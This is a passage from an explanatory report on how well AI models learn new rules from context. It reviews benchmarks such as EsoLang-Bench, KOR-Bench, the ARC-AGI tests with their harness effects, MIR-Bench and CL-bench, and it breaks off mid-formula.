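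One problem is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, so the input "5 7" should give "12". The paper prints a model's failed first attempt, `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which is only 11 characters long. Brainfuck reads characters rather than numbers, and computers store the character "5" as 53 and a space as 32. The program therefore runs like this:

| Instructions | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
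| `,` | Reads "5" | 53 | 0 |
| `>` | Moves to cell 1 | 53 | 0 |
| `,` | Reads the space | 53 | 32 |
| `[` | Cell 1 isn't zero, so the loop starts | 53 | 32 |
| `<+>-` | Adds 1 to cell 0 and takes 1 from cell 1 | 54 | 31 |
| `]` | Repeats the loop 31 more times, until cell 1 is zero | 85 | 0 |
| `<` | Moves to cell 0 | 85 | 0 |
| `.` | Prints character 85, which is "U" | 85 | 0 |

The paper gives a different output for this run, but the rules can't produce it. The loop adds the two cells correctly, but the program never reaches the 7 and treats character codes as if they were numbers. A correct program has to skip the space, convert the digits to numbers and convert the sum back to digits. It also has to handle negative numbers and 999 + 1, whose sum is too big for one cell. The cells have no names, so the programmer must remember what each one holds and where the pointer is at every step.

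### Scores on EsoLang-Bench

The benchmark uses the same 80 problems for all five languages, with 20 at each of four levels: Easy (such as adding two numbers), Medium (such as finding a Fibonacci number), Hard (such as checking that brackets balance) and Extra-Hard (such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list). A program must print exactly the right output for six test inputs.

The other languages are stranger than Brainfuck. Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can change direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts.

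Every prompt includes roughly 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language, with the full instruction set and some sample programs. One author wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only this documentation and an *interpreter*, the software that runs the programs. This is decent evidence that the documentation is sufficient, although models in the basic condition had no interpreter. The documentation has at least one mistake, a sample Brainfuck program for adding two digits that doesn't work as printed.

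Sharma and Chopra tested five models in five conditions. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved in three of those conditions. In the feedback condition, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the program's output, the expected output and any error messages.

| Language | Documentation only | With three solved examples | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
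| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, its 11.2% on Befunge-98 was the best result of any model in any condition, and no model solved any problem above the Easy level. The two remaining conditions, which added either a second model call to criticise the program or a planning stage before the coding, did no better than plain feedback.

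*EsoLang-Bench* reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points from the three solved examples, though its own table of scores gives about 0.25. According to an abstract on the ICLR conference website, in-context learning mostly activates what a model picked up in training, rather than enabling "genuine learning". Three examples are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The paper also lists these examples among the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying their solutions, yet every model scored zero on Whitespace. If the list is accurate, the models couldn't even reproduce a solution from the prompt, which is a different problem from being unable to learn a language.

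### Rare or new?

These languages are rare but not new, and models have very likely read about all of them. Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub projects tagged with each language and found 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare, compared with 684,596 for Python. All five conditions include the documentation, so there is no baseline without it, and GPT-5.4 may have solved its two Brainfuck problems without help from the documentation.

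Sharma and Chopra argue that the low scores are mainly due to scarce training data, since models can do olympiad mathematics and so can't be failing merely because the problems are hard. But Brainfuck would be harder to write than Python even for someone equally used to both. The project counts don't fit the argument very well either, since models did best on Befunge-98 and worst on Whitespace, which has more projects.

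Whitespace may simply be awkward for models to write. They kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when explicitly told not to. The paper is inconsistent about whether visible characters make a program invalid, so the scores of zero may partly reflect a strict interpreter. The authors acknowledge that proving their explanation would require an invented language and control over how much of it a model sees in training.

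### New rules in plain language

Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, avoid programming and instead adapt rules from mathematics, logic, cryptography and puzzle websites. There are 125 rules in five categories, with ten questions for each rule. An operation rule might state that a ◊ b means 3a − b and ask for 4 ◊ 5, which is 7. The table gives the average length of the rules in characters and the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly:

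| Category | Rule length | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations with new symbols | 51 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Logic | 1,549 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 52.4 |
| Ciphers | 2,437 | 82.8 | 33.2 | 42.8 |
| Puzzles | 473 | 36.8 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Fictional worlds | 4,573 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 |

These models are two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The differences between categories are more informative. Models did best on the longest rules and worst on some of the shortest, so reading the rules can't be the main difficulty. The questions about fictional worlds are multiple-choice, which helps, and the worlds come from existing films, series and games that a model may already know. Puzzles require searching for a solution, so a model can understand the rules of sudoku and still fail to solve a grid. OpenAI's o1-preview, which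 reasons at length before answering, was no better than the others at operations but about twice as good at ciphers and puzzles, which take more steps.

### Misreading, habit and losing track

A model that has all the rules can still misread one, fall back on a more familiar rule, or lose track partway through. The studies only partly separate these causes of error.

Misreading is the hardest to isolate, because errors from misreading and errors from habit both count as syntax errors. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs before running them because they broke the syntax in the documentation. Some Shakespeare programs gave lines to characters they had not introduced, which looks like misreading, but the English introductions in Whitespace programs look more like habit.

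KOR-Bench measures habit more directly. Its questions about fictional worlds have answers that differ from the real-life ones, and Ma and colleagues counted how often models gave the real-life answer. o1-preview did so on 5.2% of all questions and got 7.2% wrong altogether, so habit accounts for nearly three-quarters of its mistakes. Qwen2-0.5B, one of the smallest models, gave the real-life answer more often, but these answers made up only about a sixth of its mistakes. Stronger models seldom fall back on real-world knowledge, but their mistakes usually come from doing so.

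*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests whether models apply the rules in a prompt or fall back on habit. The prompt contains a small program in a simplified version of C and formal rules for what each instruction does. The model only has to work out what happens when the program runs. Some versions give familiar operators new meanings. For example, + might mean subtraction. Others use new symbols that only the rules define. Models have no habits about these symbols, so comparing the versions helps distinguish habit from a general inability to apply rules. The paper concludes that models often rely on what symbols usually mean.

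A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), adds programs that break one of the rules. The model has to predict whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule it broke. Open-source coding models did best on short programs under the ordinary rules. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the meanings changed. It also dropped sharply on longer and more complex programs, which suggests that the models lose track of a program's steps.

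KOR-Bench also has some evidence on losing track. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 59% of questions correctly when it got them one at a time, but 42% when a prompt contained one rule and up to ten questions. The mix of questions may have differed, so the comparison is rough.

Long sequences explain only part of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues took five of the ciphers that were hardest for models and had the models carry out one step at a time. The models still failed almost every time at spatial steps such as rotation, so splitting up a procedure doesn't help if it includes a step the model can't do.

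### What running code changes

EsoLang-Bench's feedback condition allows only five revisions. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models much more freedom. They tested six *coding agents*, which are models with tools for editing files and running programs, on the same problems in four of the languages. An agent could run its programs as often as it liked before submitting one. It had three submissions per problem and learned only how many of the hidden tests each had passed. These are the percentages of problems solved:

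| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Whitespace went from impossible to the easiest of the four, so its rarity can't have been what made it impossible.

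On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a strategy the paper calls *metaprogramming*. Opus 4.6 first tried to add two numbers with a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python, the model can refer to memory cells by name and let the generator work out the pointer movements, so it doesn't have to track either itself.

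Sharma and colleagues also ran a version that banned generators. Together with the earlier results, this gives four scores for GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck:

| Condition | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five revisions after feedback | 5 |
| Unlimited runs, no generators | 29 |
| Unlimited runs, generators allowed | 79 |

The last two rows come from a different set-up from the first two, one where the agent worked through all the problems in one session and could reuse its code. The jump from 29 to 79 is a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.4 evidently understood Brainfuck well enough to write correct generators for it, so its failures without them probably came mostly from losing track. Generators also let a model work in a language it has had far more practice with, but that language needn't be Python, since JavaScript and Rust worked about as well for GPT-5.4.

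Telling weaker models about this method hardly helped. Sharma and colleagues added written advice to their prompts, based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had done, and in another condition also supplied Python code for building generators. On Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems without help, 12 with the advice and 64 with the code added. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53 in the same conditions, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The models couldn't carry out the method the advice described, and the code already implemented much of it. More chances to run programs didn't help Haiku much either, although Opus 4.6 made good use of them.

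The agents' high scores don't prove that the agents learned the languages during the test. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the training data, and they state that they don't claim the languages were new to the models.

### Playing a game from its rules

Games add an opponent or an uncertain world, so following the rules is no longer enough to succeed. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent games and turn them into software. They trained other programs to play each game by competing against themselves. The tested models had to beat these programs, given a description of the game, the state of the board and a list of legal moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of the time, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 31% to 36%.

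These low scores are weak evidence that the models couldn't apply the rules. The models were given a list of legal moves, which left them less of the rules to apply themselves, and a person who had just read the rules might also lose most games to a well-practiced opponent.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests much newer models and compares them with people. Models get the full rulebook of an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Each model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 of them finished.

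Early models scored well below an expert human. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the human median in Epoch AI's tests and have occasionally matched the best human. Astra's scores initially jumped because it found a card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also used this card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

Epoch AI measures how much models learn from playing by comparing their scores with ten attempts to their scores with two. In July 2026, the extra attempts made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. All of them had the same rulebook from the start, so the improvement must come from things the rules don't state, such as which plans tend to work.

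## Can models work out a rule that nobody states?

Models that play *Earthborne Rangers* get the whole rulebook, but in the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver has to infer the rule from a few examples. In 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In a successor to ARC, the solver also has to work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on this version in September 2026, depending on the set-up. Models have clearly become much better at finding unstated rules, though practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of the improvement.

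### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet built ARC to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, which is also how he defines intelligence. His definition takes three things into account:

- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test cases go beyond what the practice cases teach.

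Chollet measures all three relative to the shortest program that solves the task. A system's priors, for instance, are the share of that program that the system already contains. Leaving out some weights for the value of each task, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, which counts as 1. The first starts with priors of 0.1, needs experience of 0.4 and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2. The second has most of the solution built in, with priors of 0.7, experience of 0.1 and a difficulty of 0.2, so it scores 0.2/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. Built-in knowledge lowers the second system's score because it increases the denominator and also reduces the numerator, by leaving less to generalise.

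Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, and Chollet acknowledges that ARC isn't designed to. It is meant to keep priors and experience about the same for every test-taker. Its puzzles rely only on *Core Knowledge*, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real-world objects, and they give an average of 3.3 examples each.

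One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only skill-acquisition efficiency, but agrees that such efficiency is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC can still be used to test the narrower question of whether a model can find an unstated rule, at least for coloured grids.

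### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, then has to produce the output for a new input. The grid size and every cell must be correct. Chollet originally allowed three attempts.

Here is an invented puzzle, simplified from one of his. Each grid is a single row. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

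| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . B . . | . . R B . . |
| Example 2 | R . . . . B | . . . . R B |
| Example 3 | . B . . . R | . B R . . . |

After the first example, the rule could be that red moves two cells to the right. In the second it moves four cells, so the distance isn't fixed. In the third it moves left, so the direction isn't fixed either. The remaining rule is that red slides towards blue until they touch.

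Now suppose the test input is a single column of six cells, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. The answer is a column with red in the fifth cell, just above blue. The rule "red slides along its row" fits all three examples but gives the wrong answer here. Chollet makes the general point that the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be enough for new cases. Copying the output of the most similar example, which works well for bank messages, doesn't work here either.

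### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and calls the original one ARC-AGI-1. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the earlier results. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% by training the model further during the test, which isn't in-context learning. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first language models to make real progress.

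ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps. They take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. By spring 2026, the technology news site The Decoder was already calling both tests effectively saturated.

Models may have become better at inferring a rule when they meet a new puzzle. Alternatively, they may have trained on so many similar puzzles that few of the rules are new to them. ARC Prize believes that both have happened. It credits reasoning models with the first real ability to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles, and notes that the latest models without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But *ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a developer could get round the test:

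1. A model invents puzzles in the style of ARC and tries to solve them.
2. Software checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeats the process, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened to both tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta.

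This is convincing evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but much weaker evidence that practice caused the high scores. The public puzzles had been online for years, and a model could have learned the colour code from them alone.

Practice can help. According to ARC Prize, the winner of its 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. That was eight times o3's score from earlier that year. The winning team trained a model with only four billion weights on generated puzzles, though it also kept training the model during the test. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer meet the standard Chollet set in 2019, that a good test should be impossible to practise for and should avoid tasks that anyone can generate at will.

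### Games without instructions

Chollet had also suggested an interactive test, in which the solver would ask for new cases and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is such a test. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves or what the keys do. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

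There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To check that games differed from one another, they compared programs that solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

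The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

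At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50% in the version of the results that ARC Prize published in April. These are some scores on the hidden games since then:

| Model | Date | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official | 30.16% |
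| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

### What the model gets to remember

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what goes into the model's context at each turn. The two results for Astra come from harnesses that handle the model's memory differently.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest part.

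OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output as before. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of the original failure came from forgetting.

ARC Prize now reports results for both approaches. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs at different levels of reasoning effort:

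| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. That is odd if retained reasoning matters most, since a model with no reasoning effort should have little private reasoning to retain. Compaction may explain more of the difference. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well with no effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private writes more of its thinking into its notes, which that harness keeps.

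The choice of harness affects how well a model can learn in context. A model that finds out on the first level that a certain click rotates a piece can use this on the third level only if the discovery is still in its context. The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model discovers rules and how well it predicts which discoveries it will need. People in ARC Prize's tests didn't have to rely on written notes, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether a model can learn a game's rules. However, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning it carries over.

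The Standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW notes that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

A harness can also do some of the learning for the model. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0.0% on another. A strategy that people wrote for particular games evidently doesn't transfer to every game. Keeping a model's own reasoning, by contrast, gives the model no information about any game.

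Other developers report similar jumps. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. That score would mean little if it came from the public games, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on those by replaying human moves.

### Better inference or more practice?

Astra must have learned something during play, since it couldn't have looked up the rules of hidden games. Its notes support this. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. It wrote, for example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

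Practice could still explain why Astra is so good at this. ARC Prize worries about developers who train models on large numbers of lookalike games, and it wants its official results to exclude systems trained this way. But it doesn't control how a company trains its models, and it reports no check for such training in its analysis of Astra. OpenAI had five months between the launch of the public games and Astra's release. But the public games may not be much use for practice. According to ARC Prize, one competitor said that results on them didn't reliably predict results on the hidden games.

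The two explanations conflict less for ARC-AGI-3 than for the earlier tests. Those tests use small static grids, and a developer might cover so many of the possible rules in training that a model has little left to infer. ARC-AGI-3's games are harder to cover this way because each has several mechanics and the player also has to find the goal. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, Astra would still have had to work out each hidden game's rules from its context. The result would then be good evidence of learning in games like these, but weaker evidence of learning in unfamiliar situations in general.

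ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation and "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way.

In March, models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 scored almost nothing on the new games. Some of that gap must have come from the set-up, since two memory settings later nearly tripled another model's score. Astra's success also casts doubt on reading the March scores as proof that the models had learned only one type of puzzle.

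### How people compare

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. The testers were 486 members of the public, who had no instructions and spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt.

OpenAI used the game logs to estimate that the average tester would score about 48% on ARC-AGI-3's scale. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure, because it was explaining its own model's poor results. But the estimate is plausible, since the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed it and the formula heavily penalizes extra moves. If the estimate is right, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games was not far below the average tester's score. Astra is probably above that average even with the Standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on the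 hidden games, which are harder.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected people to stay more efficient for longer.

Counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency, however. These rules don't penalize thinking, so a model can reason at length before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's definition is based on the information a learner needs, not the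 computing it does, so by that standard the number of actions is the better measure.

### Do more examples help?

ARC's puzzles give only a few examples, and some rules can't be identified from so few. A scientist looking for a law in experimental data, as in some of CL-bench's tasks, may need hundreds. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling et al., 2025) tests whether models can use that many.

They started with short functions from collections of programming exercises. GPT-4o wrote software to generate 20,000 inputs for each function, and running the function on them gave the correct outputs. The tested model sees between 4 and 2,048 of these pairs and has to predict the output for a new, usually slightly harder input. Only an exact match counts. Here are three examples of one function:

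| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 40, −13 | −13 |
| −87, 29, −27, 90 | 29, 90 |
| 48, −4, 16, −63, −32, −5, −32, −45 | −4, 16, −63, −32, −5 |

The function drops the first number and keeps each later number that is divisible by its position, counting the first number as position 0. In the second list, it keeps 29, which is divisible by 1, and 90, which is divisible by 3, but drops −27, which isn't divisible by 2. Five models failed on every test of this function, no matter how many examples they were given. Yan and colleagues removed all such functions, so the remaining 693 don't include the rules that were hardest for models.

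They tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini was the best but still scored below 70%. The paper puts most of the others, including GPT-4o, below 40%, which is hard to square with its own detailed results. Those cover 300 functions that the team picked because more examples seemed likely to help. Accuracy on them, calculated from the published figures, was:

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
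|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3% | 40.2% | 35.0% | 25.4% |

Models scored two to five points higher with 64 examples than with 16, but further examples added almost nothing, even though the functions were chosen to benefit from more examples. To find out why, Yan and colleagues filled long prompts by repeating the same 16 examples. Models did better with new examples than with repeated ones, so most of them were combining information from many cases, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The team concludes that too much information distracts the models.

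The models' accuracy was surprisingly robust to wrong examples. It fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples had an incorrect output, and it stayed reasonable even when three-quarters did. The models may be finding a rule that fits most of the examples, or they may be relying on a handful of examples and often picking correct ones.

Asking models to explain their analysis before answering usually lowered their scores, and the drop grew with more examples. The o1 models and GPT-4o mini were exceptions. Having models write a program for the rule and then running it gave mixed results. It lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by three to seven points and raised Mistral Large 2's by three to ten. Unlike the coding agents that did well in Brainfuck, the models had only one try at the program and couldn't test it on the examples, which would have exposed many wrong guesses.

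Yan and colleagues report no human scores, so MIR-Bench can't show whether people would make better use of a thousand examples. The rules also aren't all new to the models. The inputs are freshly generated, but the functions come from public exercises, so a model that sees a few sorted lists may only need to recognise that the function sorts.

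## How well do models learn from expert-written material on unfamiliar subjects?

The hidden functions in MIR-Bench are only a few lines of code, whereas people at work often have to learn from long manuals, regulations and tables of data. CL-bench, which Dou and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models on expert-written material of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best in the first tests, solving 23.7% of the tasks with the material and almost none without it. An answer that misses one requirement out of sixteen is marked the same as a blank answer, so the model's score would be very different if partial credit were given.

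### What CL-bench contains

The benchmark has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no criteria. Experts spent about 20 hours on average writing each context and its tasks. Roughly half the tasks belong to sequences in which later tasks build on the answers to earlier ones.

| Category | Typical material | Contexts | Tasks | Criteria per task | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
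| Domain knowledge | Fictional law, new financial products | 190 | 663 | 16.7 | 8,300 |
| Rule systems | Games, programming languages, standards | 140 | 566 | 14.6 | 12,200 |
| Procedures | Product manuals, workflows | 100 | 471 | 20.1 | 8,500 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements, virtual environments | 70 | 199 | 13.7 | 16,700 |

The experts made the content new in three ways. They invented it, altered something real (such as a historical event or a scientific definition), or chose material that was very recent or obscure. The last method is the least reliable because some models may have already seen the material in training. For example, one context is the rulebook of the popular board game *Gloomhaven*, recognisable from its first scenario, "Black Barrow", and another is a June 2025 paper on a forecasting model called LightGTS.

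To test whether models already knew the material, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. This is good evidence that the tasks depend on the contexts, but weaker evidence that the content is new. The *Gloomhaven* task, for instance, is "What's the summary for this?" Even someone who knew the rules by heart couldn't answer that without seeing which rulebook "this" refers to.

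### From manual to failed answer

One context is the technical manual for SkyNet Logistics, a drone delivery system. It lists the commands for navigation, payloads and safety. The model must turn an operator's request into a sequence of commands, using only those in the manual. If a request is unsafe, the model must refuse it and offer a safe alternative.

In one task, the operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator also tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command called `force_launch_override()`, which isn't in the manual. A good answer has to do three things:

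1. Recognise that the override command doesn't exist and refuse to use it.
2. Write a safe sequence that includes `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual makes mandatory.
3. Fill in the drone's number and the destination.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, but its safe alternative left out the airspace request and did not mention D-998 or Sector 4. The response met two of the four criteria, so it scored zero.

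Dou and colleagues see this as a fundamental gap. They think models can consult a document to spot a violation but struggle to gather everything a complex task needs. The missing airspace request fits that description, but the missing drone number doesn't, because the operator's request included the number, so the model didn't have to learn it from the manual.

### The first results

The team tested ten models, all of them set to reason before answering. These are the percentages of tasks that six of them solved, with the average for all ten:

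| Model | Overall | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Empirical discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
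| Average of ten | 17.2 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 11.7 |

The paper concludes from the last column that models find it harder to discover laws in data than to apply stated rules, but its more detailed results cast doubt on this. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks, more than it averaged in any of the other three categories, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. The category's low average comes from observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from virtual environments, where most models scored below 11%. Tasks in virtual environments can require following rules rather than discovering them. This category also has the longest inputs on average, which may lower its scores too.

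The form of the material seems to matter more than its subject. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. But Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on legal advice than on regulations. Regulation tasks mostly require finding and applying the right provision, while advice also involves weighing evidence and identifying whose interests are at stake. Mathematical systems were much harder than regulations, with most models below 15%, although both consist of stated rules.

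These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Epoch AI takes its CL-bench figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Developers run the tests themselves and submit the marked answers for the team to verify, according to Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family* page. The tasks and their criteria are free to download, so a newer model's high score could partly reflect training on them.

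### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Under CL-bench's all-or-nothing rule, a model can get most of the details right and still solve few tasks. Suppose that each task has the average of 16.6 criteria and that a model meets each one independently with probability *p*. The share of tasks it solves is then

S = p^16.6

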